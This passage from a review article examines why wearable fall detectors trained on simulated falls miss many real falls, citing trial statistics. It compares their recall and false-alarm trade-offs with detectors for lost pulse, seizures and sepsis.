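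Personalisation is therefore better suited to reducing false alarms, which can indirectly reduce misses. If a detector learns that one wearer always drops heavily into a particular chair, it can run at a lower threshold without raising more false alarms. In *Personalized fall detection monitoring system based on learning from the user movements*, Vallabh, Malekian and colleagues (2020) build the model from the wearer's own movements, an approach they recommend wherever one class of data is hard to collect. Like other one-class models, it can mistake a new activity, such as a hobby, for a fall.

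### Pooling falls from many people

FARSEEING pools recordings of real falls. Palmerini and colleagues ran their tests on it, as did Aderinola and colleagues. Recordings from different devices have to be comparable before they can be pooled. Palmerini and colleagues combined recordings from phones worn on a belt with recordings from dedicated sensors taped to the skin, so they had to cut off every signal at 2 g.

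Much larger collections are possible where people fall often and recording is continuous. *The Effect of Fall Biomechanics on Risk for Hip Fracture* uses video of 2,377 falls by 646 residents of two Canadian care homes, filmed between 2007 and 2018. That is more than eleven times as many falls as FARSEEING has. The cameras covered only common areas and recorded no acceleration. Software can estimate sensor signals from video, and these films would be well suited to testing it, though at 15 to 30 frames a second a sharp impact may last only a few frames.

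Detectors in everyday use could record falls faster still. Ten thousand older people who average 0.3 falls a year would have about 3,000 falls annually. Privacy is an obstacle, and federated learning is one response to it. Each device trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only its model changes to a server, which combines them. Rao and colleagues trained their detector this way but did not test it on real-world falls.

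At 0.3 falls per wearer per year, about 97% of devices would record no fall in a given month, so nearly all the updates would come from ordinary movement. Yasmin and colleagues' results suggest that such updates could lower recall unless the server limits their influence. The labels would also depend on alarms that wearers confirm, so the pool would contain mostly hard falls and few of the slow slides that the detector misses, unless wearers and carers could also report falls that raised no alarm.

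## Detectors built on simulated falls and tested on real ones

Recording real falls takes years, so most developers train and test on simulated ones. *Deep Neural Network for the Detections of Fall and Physical Activities* (2023) describes a typical recording, in which 32 healthy volunteers with an average age of 21.5 fell onto a thick mattress. Each performed four kinds of fall and seven kinds of ordinary activity, and repeated every movement three times. That makes at least 384 falls, more than the 208 in FARSEEING.

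*On the Heterogeneity of Existing Repositories of Movements* (Casilari, Santoyo-Ramón and Cano-García, 2020) reviews the public datasets for wearable fall detectors. In most of them, every volunteer was under 60. The few older participants performed ordinary activities but almost never simulated falls, because falling on purpose is dangerous at their age.

### How simulated falls differ from real ones

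A volunteer simulating a fall knows that it is coming and that the floor is soft. Someone who trips at home tries to prevent the fall by stepping, twisting or grabbing something. Aziz, Klenk and colleagues (2017) note in *Validation of accuracy of SVM-based fall detection system* that simulated falls may lack these attempts because the volunteer intends to fall.

*Comparison of acceleration signals of simulated and real-world backward falls* (Klenk, Becker and colleagues, 2011) compared real falls by four older people with simulated falls by 18 young volunteers. In one experiment, the real falls varied more and had sharper changes in acceleration, but in the other, every value was higher in the simulated falls. The direction of the difference can therefore change with the way volunteers fall, so no single correction factor would make simulated falls match real ones.

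Mats should soften simulated falls, and *An Unobtrusive Fall Detection and Alerting System* gives this as a reason why its acceleration values could not match those of real falls. None of its volunteers was over 45. But simulated falls can produce harder impacts than real ones, even with a mat. Bourke and colleagues recorded young people falling onto large crash mats and set an impact threshold of 3.52 g for a sensor on the trunk. When Bagalà and colleagues applied the same method to real falls, they had to lower the threshold to 1.79 g to detect all 29.

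At the original threshold, the detector would have missed at least 15 of those 29 falls. These 15 were recorded by sensors that measured up to 2 g on each axis. None reached that limit, so their acceleration magnitudes stayed below 3.46 g, which is under the threshold.

Real falls also end in more ways than simulated ones. Of the 32 falls that Bagalà and colleagues collected, four ended on a bed or sofa, one against a desk, and four hit a wall or locker before the floor. Some people landed on their knees or buttocks and never lay down.

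Simulated datasets differ from one another too. Casilari and colleagues compared several and found significant differences even between activities that require similar effort. The sensors took from 10 to 200 readings a second, and the laboratories chose different movements. Casilari and colleagues also cite earlier work in which detectors trained on one simulated dataset did much worse on another, so a good score on one dataset may not carry over even to another laboratory's simulated falls.

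### How balancing with simulated falls hides the problem

Adding simulated falls is an easy way to balance a dataset. Suppose a developer has 1,000 ordinary windows and ten real falls, five of them soft slides. Adding 990 hard simulated falls makes the two classes equal, but the training data still contain only one soft slide for every 200 ordinary windows, and soft slides have dropped from 50% of the fall class to 0.5%. A classifier could miss all five and make only five errors in 2,000 windows.

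Testing on more simulated falls would not reveal the falls that a detector misses, because both the training set and the test set lack them. If a detector catches 98% of hard falls and 20% of soft ones, its recall is 98% on a test set of hard simulated falls and 59% among people whose falls are half hard and half soft.

The class mix in a laboratory dataset is also a poor guide to false alarms. *Wrist-Based Fall Detection* (2024) pools three simulated datasets with a total of about 1,300 fall samples and 28,000 others. Falls make up 4.5% of the total and get extra weight in training. The detector reaches a recall of 90.57% and a specificity of 96.91%. It classifies a new two-second window every second, so this specificity means about 110 false positives per hour of similar movement. The recall was measured entirely on acted falls, none of them performed by the older volunteers.

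### Thirteen published algorithms on 29 real falls

In 2012, Bagalà and colleagues ran the first systematic comparison of fall-detection algorithms on real falls. They tested thirteen published algorithms, all using fixed thresholds rather than machine learning, on recordings from a sensor worn on the lower back. Readers can calculate how many falls each algorithm caught from its reported accuracy and precision.

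| Algorithms | Recall in the original laboratory tests | Real falls caught, out of 29 |
|---|---|---|
| Eight by Kangas and colleagues | 76% to 97% | 4 to 16 |
| One by Chen and colleagues | not reported | 22 |
| One by Bourke and colleagues (2008) | no falls occurred in the trial | 21 |
| One by Bourke and colleagues (2010) | 100% | 24 |
| Two by Bourke and colleagues (2007), with thresholds reset on these 29 falls | not comparable | 29 |

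The average recall was 57%, the figure that later papers usually repeat. That average includes the last two algorithms, which caught every fall only because Bagalà and colleagues had set the thresholds on the same falls. Without those two, the average is 49%.

The two retuned algorithms also raised the most false alarms. In one-day recordings from three people, each raised between 22 and 85 a day, while the algorithms by Kangas and colleagues raised fewer than nine. The 2010 algorithm was the best compromise, with about five a day, compared with 0.6 a day in its original tests.

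Many misses came from rules that fit laboratory falls better than real ones. The algorithms by Kangas and colleagues raised an alarm only if the person was lying down two seconds after impact, which excluded people who had landed on their knees or against a walker. Some also required a minimum speed before impact, but real falls were often slower. Adding this speed check to one algorithm reduced the number of falls it detected from 14 to nine. Each extra rule can prevent false alarms but can also cause missed falls.

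The sample was small and unusual. Nearly all the falls came from nine people in studies of progressive supranuclear palsy, a rare disease similar to Parkinson's that causes frequent falls, so the percentages might be different for other older people. Bagalà and colleagues also excluded three falls that exceeded the sensor's range, which left out some of the hardest impacts. Those three falls can't explain the drop from the laboratory figures, which ranged from 76% to 100%. Detecting all of them would have raised the 49% average to only about 54%.

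### Two devices in daily use

A fall detector worn on a belt or lanyard caught only 25% of real falls, although its maker claimed a recall of about 94%. According to Palmerini and colleagues, the maker's figure came from falls simulated by 59 people. The 25% comes from a trial in Chaudhuri's 2015 dissertation, *Examining the Feasibility and Acceptability of a Fall Detection Device*. Eighteen people with an average age of 86 tried a prototype of the device for up to four months.

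The 25% means the device caught one fall out of four. It missed a light fall into another person's lap, a fall when a chair leg broke, and a fall by a woman whose bathrobe caught in her recliner. With so few falls, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 81%. The result is still enough to reject the maker's figure for these wearers, because a device with a true recall of 94% would have less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of catching one or none of the four.

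Eight more falls happened when people weren't wearing the device, four of them while it was in the charger. One participant fell at night, hit her head and went without help until she walked into the lobby in the morning. Counting every fall, the device raised an alarm for one in twelve, so the probability of failure on demand was 92%.

The fall that the device detected shows that an alarm doesn't guarantee help. A woman fell backwards in a theatre and lost consciousness. The device called the front desk of her residence, but she couldn't speak, and its GPS placed her in a large body of water.

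The device also raised 83 false alarms in 1,075 days with usable data, or about one per person every 13 days. Thirty-five came during normal activity such as sitting or cleaning, and 14 came from dropping the device. Nine of the 18 participants chose to leave the trial early, and common reasons included false alarms and the device's size and weight. However, Chaudhuri found no significant difference in how often people used the device in the five days before and after a false alarm. People seem to have tolerated single alarms better than a long series of them.

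A larger trial had a similar result. Lipsitz, Tchalla and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of an Automated Falls Detection Device in Nursing Home Residents*, gave an investigational pendant to 62 residents in Boston who had all fallen in the previous year. Over six months, staff recorded 89 falls, and the pendant detected 17 of them (19%). For at least 23 of the 37 residents who fell, it detected no falls. Of its 128 alarms, 111 matched no fall in the staff's records.

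The comparison was lenient in one way, because an alarm counted as correct if it came within an eight-hour window of the recorded fall. It was strict in others. Staff counted anyone they unexpectedly found on the floor, including people who may have slid down slowly, while the pendant relied on detecting a rapid change of position. Some of the 111 false alarms may also have been real falls after which the resident got up before anyone came. Neither point is likely to account for all 72 missed falls.

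### Two favourable results

Aziz and colleagues had more success with a support vector machine trained only on simulated falls. They had studied videos of real falls in care homes, where the most common causes were shifting weight wrongly (41%) and tripping (21%). Ten young adults watched such videos and imitated the falls. The training data also included near-falls, in which the volunteers lost their balance but recovered, so that the classifier would not treat every stumble as a fall.

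In about 386 hours of testing on 19 older people, nine in a Canadian care home and ten in a German geriatric department, the detector caught eight of ten real falls and raised 36 false alarms. Both missed falls were by the same patient.

Eight out of ten has a confidence interval of about 44% to 97%, so the test can't show whether this detector is better than the best of the thirteen algorithms. Carefully choreographing the simulated falls may have helped, but Aziz and colleagues did not train a second version on ordinary simulated falls for comparison.

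The same detector raised no false alarms in 28.6 hours with five young adults. At the older group's rate it would have raised about 2.7, so the zero could be luck. Still, a developer who had tested only on young people would have reported perfect specificity. Aziz and colleagues suspect that the training mix, 210 falls and 390 non-falls, caused some of the false alarms. Training on more ordinary movement from older people would probably reduce them, and that movement is far easier to record than falls. Changing only the ratio of falls to non-falls would mostly shift the alarm threshold, which would lower recall somewhat.

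*Sensitivity and false alarm rate of a fall sensor* reports the other favourable result, from a longer trial of a prototype. Sixteen older people wore the sensor for a combined 15,500 hours, and it detected 12 of 15 real falls. It raised a false alarm about every 20 hours, or roughly 760 in total. The table compares these tests with the smartphone trial by Harari and colleagues.

| Test | Real falls caught | Recall, with 95% confidence interval | False alarms per person |
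|---|---|---|---|
| Lipsitz and colleagues | 17 of 89 | 19% (12% to 29%) | one in about 100 days, if worn throughout |
| Chaudhuri | 1 of 4 | 25% (1% to 81%) | one in 13 days |
| Harari and colleagues | 27 of 37 | 73% (56% to 86%) | one in 46 days |
| Aziz and colleagues | 8 of 10 | 80% (44% to 97%) | one in 11 hours |
| *Sensitivity and false alarm rate of a fall sensor* | 12 of 15 | 80% (52% to 96%) | one in 20 hours |

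The two detectors with 80% recall raised false alarms far more often than the two that missed most falls. A person who wore either high-recall detector for 12 hours a day would get a false alarm every day or two. Some of the difference in recall may therefore come from where the developers set the alarm threshold. A company has a reason to set it high if it expects customers to return a device that annoys them with false alarms.

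The threshold can't explain everything, because the phone detected 73% of falls with very few false alarms. But its users were all 70 or younger, so their falls may have been easier to detect than those of people in their eighties.

### The same classifiers on simulated and real falls

All of these tests changed the device, the wearers and the definition of a fall at the same time. Aderinola and colleagues kept more of these factors constant in their 2026 comparison. They trained six methods on FallAllD, a dataset with 465 simulated falls by 14 people wearing a sensor at the waist. They then tested each trained model on held-out simulated falls and on real falls from FARSEEING, without adapting it between the two tests. The last column shows how the same methods did when trained on real falls.

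| Method | Recall, simulated falls | Recall, real falls | Precision, real falls | F-measure, simulated | F-measure, real | F-measure, real, after training on real falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QUANT | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| MiniRocket | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Mantis | 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| WEASEL | 0.95 | 0.24 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
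| MrSQM | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| FallLM | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.64 |

The four methods that do best when trained on real falls lost about half or more of their recall when trained on simulated falls and tested on real ones. Mantis, which had the highest score on simulated falls, missed 63% of the real ones. The four methods' precision stayed fairly high, so they raised few false alarms, but they detected only the real falls that looked like laboratory falls.

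The reason is visible in FallLM, which classifies windows of sensor data by readable patterns of movement and impact strength. After training on simulated falls, the 20 patterns that counted most strongly towards a fall all included a high impact, above 2.5 g. After training on real falls, the top patterns also included some with medium impacts.

QUANT's recall and precision work out to about 0.16 false alarms per hour after training on simulated falls, against 0.5 after training on real ones. Lowering the threshold of the model trained on simulated falls may therefore recover part of the lost recall before its false alarms reach the same rate. Aderinola and colleagues did not try this, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the loss comes from poor ranking and how much from a badly placed threshold. A developer would need some real falls to choose the new threshold.

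### Why features in physical units transferred better

FallLM had the smallest drop, from 0.74 to 0.67. Aderinola and colleagues attribute this to its impact levels, which have fixed boundaries at 1.8 and 2.5 g. A 2.5 g impact means the same thing in a laboratory in one country as in a bedroom in another, while the detailed shape of the signal depends on how people fall.

They tested the explanation by changing the impact levels and repeating the transfer. Without any impact information, the F-measure on real falls was only 0.42, mostly because of false alarms. With twelve finer levels learned from the simulated data, it was 0.46, because the detector missed 65% of the falls. Those twelve levels were also in units of g, so using physical units was not enough. A coarse scale whose boundaries did not come from the simulated falls did help.

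Some common preprocessing removes physical units. *Wrist-Based Fall Detection*, for example, rescales all signals to between −1 and 1 to make its datasets comparable. If each dataset is divided by its own maximum, a value of 0.5 means 4 g in a dataset that reaches 8 g and 8 g in one that reaches 16 g.

FallLM's advantage is less certain than the small drop suggests. It had by far the lowest score on simulated falls, so its score had less room to drop. On real falls it scored 0.67 and QUANT scored 0.62, but FallLM's score varied by about 0.09 between test groups, so its lead could be due to chance. FallLM's precision rose from 0.59 on simulated data to 0.68 on real data, but precision depends on how much vigorous activity the test recordings contain, and that differed between the datasets. The results also come from only one simulated dataset and one real one.

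It still misses low-impact falls. Aderinola and colleagues present it as a way to test the principle, not as a detector to deploy.

### What evaluations of products measure

Reviews disagree about whether fall detectors work. The umbrella review *Are wearable devices effective for preventing and detecting falls* (2021) calls wearable devices accurate and effective at detecting falls. Broadley and colleagues found in 2018 that systems perform poorly when researchers retest them on real-world data. The second finding is more relevant to a buyer, and the tests by Chaudhuri and by Lipsitz and colleagues support it.

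Hospitals and care homes already use detection systems, but many evaluations report outcomes other than recall. *Digital Healthcare Approaches for Fall Detection and Prediction in Older Adults*, a 2025 systematic review, includes nine studies that compared the number of falls with and without a system. Most hospital trials of pressure sensors found no significant difference, and one study found an average of 1.6 fewer falls a month. One trial found 44% fewer injuries and another found 60% more, but either result could be due to chance.

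The number of falls is a poor measure of a detector's miss rate, because a detector can't prevent the fall it reacts to. A detector may even raise the recorded number, because staff learn about falls they would otherwise have missed. A bed sensor that warns staff when a patient starts to get up can prevent falls, but only if a nurse arrives in time.

A recent US hospital rollout is of this second kind. Health Data Management's *Emory expanded AI fall alerts to five hospitals* (2026) reports that Emory Healthcare extended a system with laser-based sensors to five more hospitals after a pilot unit recorded fewer falls and injuries. The manufacturer's founder estimates that the system can detect signs 30 to 60 seconds before some patients rise, but the article doesn't give its recall. The pilot was a quality-improvement project, so it can't separate the effect of the sensors from that of the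 new routines around them.

Video systems can measure how long people stay on the floor after a fall, which is the harm that an alert should reduce. *Reduction of Time on the Ground Related to Real-Time Video Detection* measured this over ten months in six Californian care facilities for people with dementia, with cameras in the bedrooms of residents who had consented. Residents' bathrooms had no cameras, so falls there went undetected. If the times come only from falls that the cameras recorded, the average leaves out the people who waited longest.

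Other reports describe single successes. *Real World Evidence of Wearable Smartbelt for Mitigation of Fall Impact* includes the case of an 83-year-old woman who fell alone in her room in the early morning while wearing a belt that inflates airbags when it senses a fall. The belt inflated and sent an alert, and nurses found no injury. Such cases show that the device can work on a real fall, but estimating its recall also requires counting the falls it missed, using a source independent of the belt, such as staff records or video.

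## The same problem in alarms for lost pulse, seizures and sepsis

Cardiac arrests, epileptic seizures and sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) are also rare in monitoring data. Developers of alarms for them face the same trade-off between missed events and false alarms as developers of fall detectors. Results differ widely, and rarity explains only part of the difference. Much also depends on whether developers can record real events and on who or what checks an alarm before help sets out.

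### Lost pulse

When the heart stops, the pulse disappears, and survival depends on how soon someone starts resuscitation. Edgar, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Automated cardiac arrest detection using wrist-derived photoplethysmography during withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment*, report 50 to 100 arrests outside hospital per 100,000 people a year. About half happen without a witness, and fewer than 5% of the people in those cases survive. At that incidence, there would be one arrest in every 1,000 to 2,000 years of watch wear, which makes arrests 300 to 600 times rarer than falls among older people living at home.

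Google researchers published a detector for lost pulse in *Nature* in 2025. Shah and Sunshine (2025), in *Loss of Pulse Detection on the Google Pixel Watch 3*, describe how it works:

1. An optical sensor shines green light into the skin and measures how the blood volume changes with each heartbeat. The process starts if this signal drops suddenly while the wrist is still.
2. A neural network uses the optical and movement data to estimate the probability that the pulse has just stopped.
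3. The watch switches on more lights and light detectors to look for a weak pulse.
4. If it finds none, it vibrates and asks whether the wearer is all right. A tap or a deliberate movement ends the process.
5. After 15 seconds without a response, the watch sounds an alarm and starts a 20-second countdown, then calls emergency services. According to Google's *Loss of Pulse Detection* (2025), the instructions for users, moving the wrist no longer cancels the call at this stage.

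The developers could not wait for real cardiac arrests, because recording a few hundred would take millions of person-years. They began with patients whose hearts doctors had briefly stopped to test an implanted defibrillator. Cutting off the blood supply to a volunteer's arm with an inflated cuff produced a similar signal at the wrist, and is safer and easier to repeat. The clearance summary from the FDA (2025) describes a development dataset with over 100,000 hours of ordinary wear and 99 people with simulated pulse loss.

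This simulation is better validated than most simulated falls, because the developers compared it with hearts that had really stopped. But both the cuff and the defibrillator test stop the pulse abruptly. Edgar and colleagues note that the Google detector assumes a rapid change, whereas 60% to 80% of arrests outside hospital involve rhythms that a defibrillator cannot correct, and blood pressure may drop gradually before them. A gradual loss of pulse may be as hard for this watch to detect as a slow slide from a bed is for a fall detector.

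The watch detected 69.3% of simulated events in 135 people. After adjusting for its performance following simulated collapses, recall was 64.5%, which means about a 36% chance of missing an event. According to Google's instructions, the feature is not meant to catch every event and is not intended for people at high risk of sudden cardiac death, such as those with coronary artery disease. Its intended users therefore don't include the people most likely to need the alarm.

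In exchange, false emergency calls are very rare. The validation study had one in 7.75 years of wear, which the FDA summary gives as a specificity of 99.965% per day, or one day with a false call in about 2,800. Two other studies, in which hundreds of people wore the watch during everyday life, together had one in over 21 years of wear. A single call is weak evidence of a rate, so the second result is compatible with anything from one call every four years to one every 800 years. After launch, the watch placed an average of one call per 75 person-years.

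Even at that rate, most calls would be false. A million people wearing the watch all year would trigger about 13,300 calls. If they had arrests at the general population's rate, 500 to 1,000 would occur, and the watch would detect about 320 to 650. That is 20 to 40 calls for each detected arrest, and probably more in practice, because the intended users are healthier than average and take the watch off to charge it.

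At a seminar reported in UniSR's *Loss of Pulse* (2026), Sunshine said the developers prioritized keeping false calls low because emergency services are a public resource and they did not want to overload them. He also reported no complaints from those services about excess calls.

A miss rate of over a third is easier to accept here because so few people survive an unwitnessed cardiac arrest without an alarm. In the Seattle area, 4% survive an unwitnessed arrest, compared with 20% for a witnessed one. Shah and Sunshine calculate from this difference that turning six unwitnessed arrests into witnessed ones would save one life. With a recall of 64.5%, a detector would have to monitor about ten unwitnessed arrests to save one life. The estimate assumes that an automatic call helps as much as a bystander, who can start chest compressions before the ambulance arrives.

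Tests on real arrests are only beginning. Edgar and colleagues tested a different wristband on intensive care patients as doctors withdrew their life support. In the final test group, it detected all 23 arrests (95% confidence interval 82% to 100%) and raised one false alert in 172.5 hours. The patients were sedated and motionless, so the test excluded the movement that causes many false alarms at home. Even at that rate, continuous wear would produce about 50 false alerts a year, though wearers could cancel many of them if prompted.

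*Out-of-hospital cardiac arrest detection by a wearable* describes a man whose heart stopped while he was cycling. Researchers later analysed his wristband data and found that his pulse vanished 8 to 10 seconds before he fell. A detector that looks for a sudden drop in pulse while the wrist is still, such as Google's, could miss such an arrest or detect it late. Edgar and colleagues note that European resuscitation guidelines from 2025 recommend using wearable arrest detectors only within formal research programmes.

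### Seizures

Wearable seizure detectors work best for tonic-clonic seizures, in which the body stiffens and then jerks rhythmically. These seizures are a major risk factor for sudden death in epilepsy, especially when the person is alone.

Seizures, unlike cardiac arrests, are common enough among the intended users that researchers can record real ones. Hospitals monitor people with epilepsy using video and electrodes on the scalp, so neurologists can mark when each seizure starts and ends. *Artificial Intelligence for Improving the Management of People With Epilepsy* describes a project that recorded over 36,000 hours of wrist movement from 384 patients in eight European units, 70 of whom had at least one convulsive seizure.

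Onorati, Regalia and colleagues (2021), in *Prospective Study of a Multimodal Convulsive Seizure Detection Wearable System*, tested a wristband that combines an accelerometer with a sensor for changes in sweating. Several of the researchers worked for the manufacturer, Empatica. The training data included everyday movements that resemble a convulsion, such as brushing teeth, clapping and cycling over rough ground, which are the difficult negative examples that random undersampling tends to delete.

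The developers stopped changing the algorithm before testing it on 152 new patients, who had 66 convulsive seizures in 429 days, or one every six or seven days. It detected 61 of the 66. Recall, corrected for patients who had several seizures, was 92% in children and 94% in adults. Children had 1.26 false alarms a day and adults 0.57, probably because children move more. There were no false alarms during rest, which matters because many of the most dangerous seizures happen at night.

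Onorati and colleagues also ran the recordings through a less sensitive setting called Active mode, which reduced false alarms by 68%. The abstract gives Active mode's recall as 95%, which is higher than for either age group at the normal setting, so it is unclear how many detections were lost by switching to it.

Other studies broadly agree. Mohamed, Shaikh and Piaggio (2026), in *Automated seizure detection using wearable devices*, pooled 31 studies of tonic-clonic seizures and found a recall of 89.9% with 1.43 false alarms a day. Wrist devices had similar recall and 1.7 false alarms a day. Recall in individual studies ranged from 48% to 100%.

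Results are worse for focal seizures, which begin in one part of the brain and may involve little movement. Across nine studies, pooled recall was 73.5%, with 2.85 false alarms a day. Like soft falls, these seizures produce a weaker signal, so a detector either misses more of them or raises more false alarms.

Seizure detectors seem to lose much less recall between hospital and home than fall detectors trained on simulated falls lose in real use. *The Challenging Path to Developing a Mobile Health Device for Epilepsy* (Hubbard, Beniczky and Ryvlin, 2021) lists studies in which a wrist device called Epi-care had a recall of 89.7% and 0.2 false alarms a day in hospital, and 90% and 0.1 in the field. One likely reason is that developers train and test these devices on real convulsions, which look much the same in a hospital bed as at home. Hospital results can still differ between studies, as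 with a smartwatch that detected 31% of convulsive seizures in one and 92.3% in another.

Precision can drop sharply at home even if recall stays the same. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, a review, describes an Apple Watch algorithm that detected all 19 seizures in hospital units and all ten at home. Its precision was 68% in hospital and 22% at home, and its false alarms rose from 0.05 to 0.13 a day.

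These figures imply one seizure about every 9 days in hospital and every 27 days at home. If the false alarm rate had stayed at 0.05, the lower seizure rate would have reduced precision to about 42%. The additional false alarms account for the rest of the drop. Only three of the home users had seizures, so the recall and seizure rate at home are uncertain.

The same review describes an armband that 68 patients wore for a total of 788 nights. Before the classifier ran, a simple threshold discarded 81% of the signal. It also discarded 6% of the seizures, so recall could not exceed 94%. The final recall was 76%, with 0.165 false alarms an hour, or about 1.3 in an eight-hour night.

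Misses are also hard to count in home studies. Mohamed and colleagues cite research in which patients failed to report 55.5% of their recorded seizures, and 85.8% of those that happened during sleep. These figures cover all types of seizure, and convulsive ones are harder to overlook. Still, a home study that relies on a diary can overestimate recall, just as a fall study that relies on reported falls can.

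### Sepsis

Sepsis can damage organs and kill within days, and early treatment improves survival. In 2018, Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records, released a model that uses data in each patient's record to recalculate their risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. An alert is useful mainly if it comes before doctors suspect sepsis.

The best-known test of this first version is *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021), which covers 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of them (7%). At a threshold of 6, the model missed 1,709 of these cases (67%), although it raised alerts in 18% of stays. Of the 6,971 stays with alerts, 843 involved sepsis, a precision of 12%. The model's AUROC was 0.63.

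Many of the true alerts added little. Only 183 of the patients the model flagged had sepsis and had not received timely antibiotics, so staff would have had to respond to 38 flagged stays to find one such patient.

This result came mainly from poor ranking, not rarity, since sepsis was far more common in these data than falls are in any continuous recording. Epic had reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, but *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* gives a pooled figure of 0.65 from outside tests.

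Part of the gap came from the definition of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers explains that Epic relied on billing codes, which he considered imprecise. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so a score that rises afterwards comes too late to help.

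Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses boosted trees, and hospitals can adjust it to their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems, with sepsis in 3.3% of them. They set each system's threshold to give 60% recall.

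| Health system | Threshold for 60% recall | AUROC | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 14 | 0.82 | 13% |
| Oregon | 29 | 0.85 | 26% |
| Emory | 37 | 0.90 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 0.92 | 20% |

The second version ranked patients better at every site. At the same recall, the first version's precision was only 7% to 14%, so the improvement did not come from moving the threshold. But the thresholds ranged from 14 to 37 across sites, so a hospital that copied another's could miss far more cases than it expected. The AUROC was lowest in Michigan and Oregon, the two sites that were each a single specialist centre, even though sepsis was more common there.

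Wong and colleagues' 60% recall excludes patients who developed sepsis in the first hour, because the model's scores are unreliable then if the patient has no blood count yet. These patients made up 10% to 30% of all sepsis cases, depending on the site. If those cases count as misses, as falls do when the device is in a drawer, recall drops to between 42% and 54%.

The alert burden also looks heavier when researchers score each prediction separately. Staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours.

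In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) compared the two ways of scoring on the same 31,951 Boston-area hospital stays, using the standard version of the sepsis model without local adjustment.

| Scoring method | AUROC | Precision | False alerts per true alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| One result per hospital stay | 0.86 | 14.5% | 6 |
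| Every prediction separately | 0.62 | 4% | 24 |

Scoring by hospital stay ignores false alerts that a patient with sepsis triggers long before the sepsis begins. Patients without sepsis also stayed in hospital for a median of 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for those with it, which gave the model fewer chances to raise a false alert. Merging alarms often gives a fairer picture of what the wearer experiences in fall detection, but in a hospital it can hide repeated alerts that staff have to deal with.

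Many hospitals silence a patient's alerts for several hours after one appears. In Tuttle and colleagues' simulation, an eight-hour silence reduced the AUROC to 0.53, close to guessing. They suggest that an early false alert can suppress the alert that would have come just before sepsis.

### How these alarms compare with fall detectors

The table uses one test or device for each emergency. False alarms are those that reach the person or service expected to respond, except in the sepsis figures, which count flagged hospital visits.

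| Alarm | How often the event occurs | Recall | False alarms per detected event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls (smartphone trial) | once in 56 days | 73% | 1.7 |
| Lost pulse (Google watch) | once in 1,000 to 2,000 years | 65%, simulated | about 20 to 40 |
| Seizures (Apple Watch at home) | about once in 27 days | 10 of 10 | 3.5 |
| Sepsis (Epic, second version) | 3.3% of hospital visits | 60% | 3 to 7 |

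Seizure detectors have better training data than fall detectors because patients have real convulsions in hospital while cameras and electrodes record them, whereas an older person's fall usually happens at home without a camera. Fall detectors have more real events available than pulse detectors, but few developers use those events. But real events are not enough by themselves. Hospitals have thousands of sepsis cases on record, yet the first Epic model missed two thirds of them, because sepsis has no clear starting point and its labels depend on what doctors do.

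A second check works best for lost pulse. Someone whose heart has stopped can't respond, so prompting the wearer before calling for help can remove false alarms while losing almost no real ones. In use, wearers cleared more than 98% of the Google watch's prompts. The watch made one call per 75 person-years, which implies more than 50 prompts per call, or an average of at least one prompt per wearer every 18 months.

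A prompt is less reliable after a fall, because many people stay conscious, and someone who fears a hospital stay may cancel a real alarm. The prompts would also be far more frequent. QUANT, the best classifier in the costream study, raises about four false alarms in a 12-hour day. If the wearer cancelled 98% of them, a call centre would receive one every 12 days, but the wearer would still have to respond about four times a day.

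In hospital, a nurse can check a sepsis alert at the bedside. Wong and colleagues recommend such checks, but each one takes staff time. Care home staff can check fall alarms in the same way.

Missed events are easiest to find in hospital, where researchers can compare alerts with records afterwards. Even there, the sepsis definition that Wong and colleagues used requires a body fluid culture and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody recognised or treated does not count as a miss. An alert may also prompt a doctor to order those tests and drugs, which makes the model look more accurate. When a watch misses a cardiac arrest, someone will probably notice the death, but the miss comes to light only if somebody connects the death with the watch. The FDA summary gives real-world figures for prompts and calls but none for missed arrests. Often only the person who fell and their family know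 about a missed fall.

Different people also chose the trade-offs between missed emergencies and false alarms. Google's developers gave priority to keeping false calls rare, and the FDA cleared the watch although the lower bound of the confidence interval for its adjusted recall was 55.7%. For the Empatica wristband, the FDA required a lower bound above 70% and fewer than two false alarms a day. These two decisions reflect very different base rates, and also that a false pulse alarm goes to a public emergency service, while a seizure alarm usually goes to a carer.

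Hospitals set their own sepsis thresholds, so the organisation that pays for the extra work also decides how many cases to miss, and patients have no say. For fall detectors, the manufacturer usually decides. A setting like the seizure wristband's Active mode could give wearers some choice, if the manufacturer tells them how many more events the device would miss.
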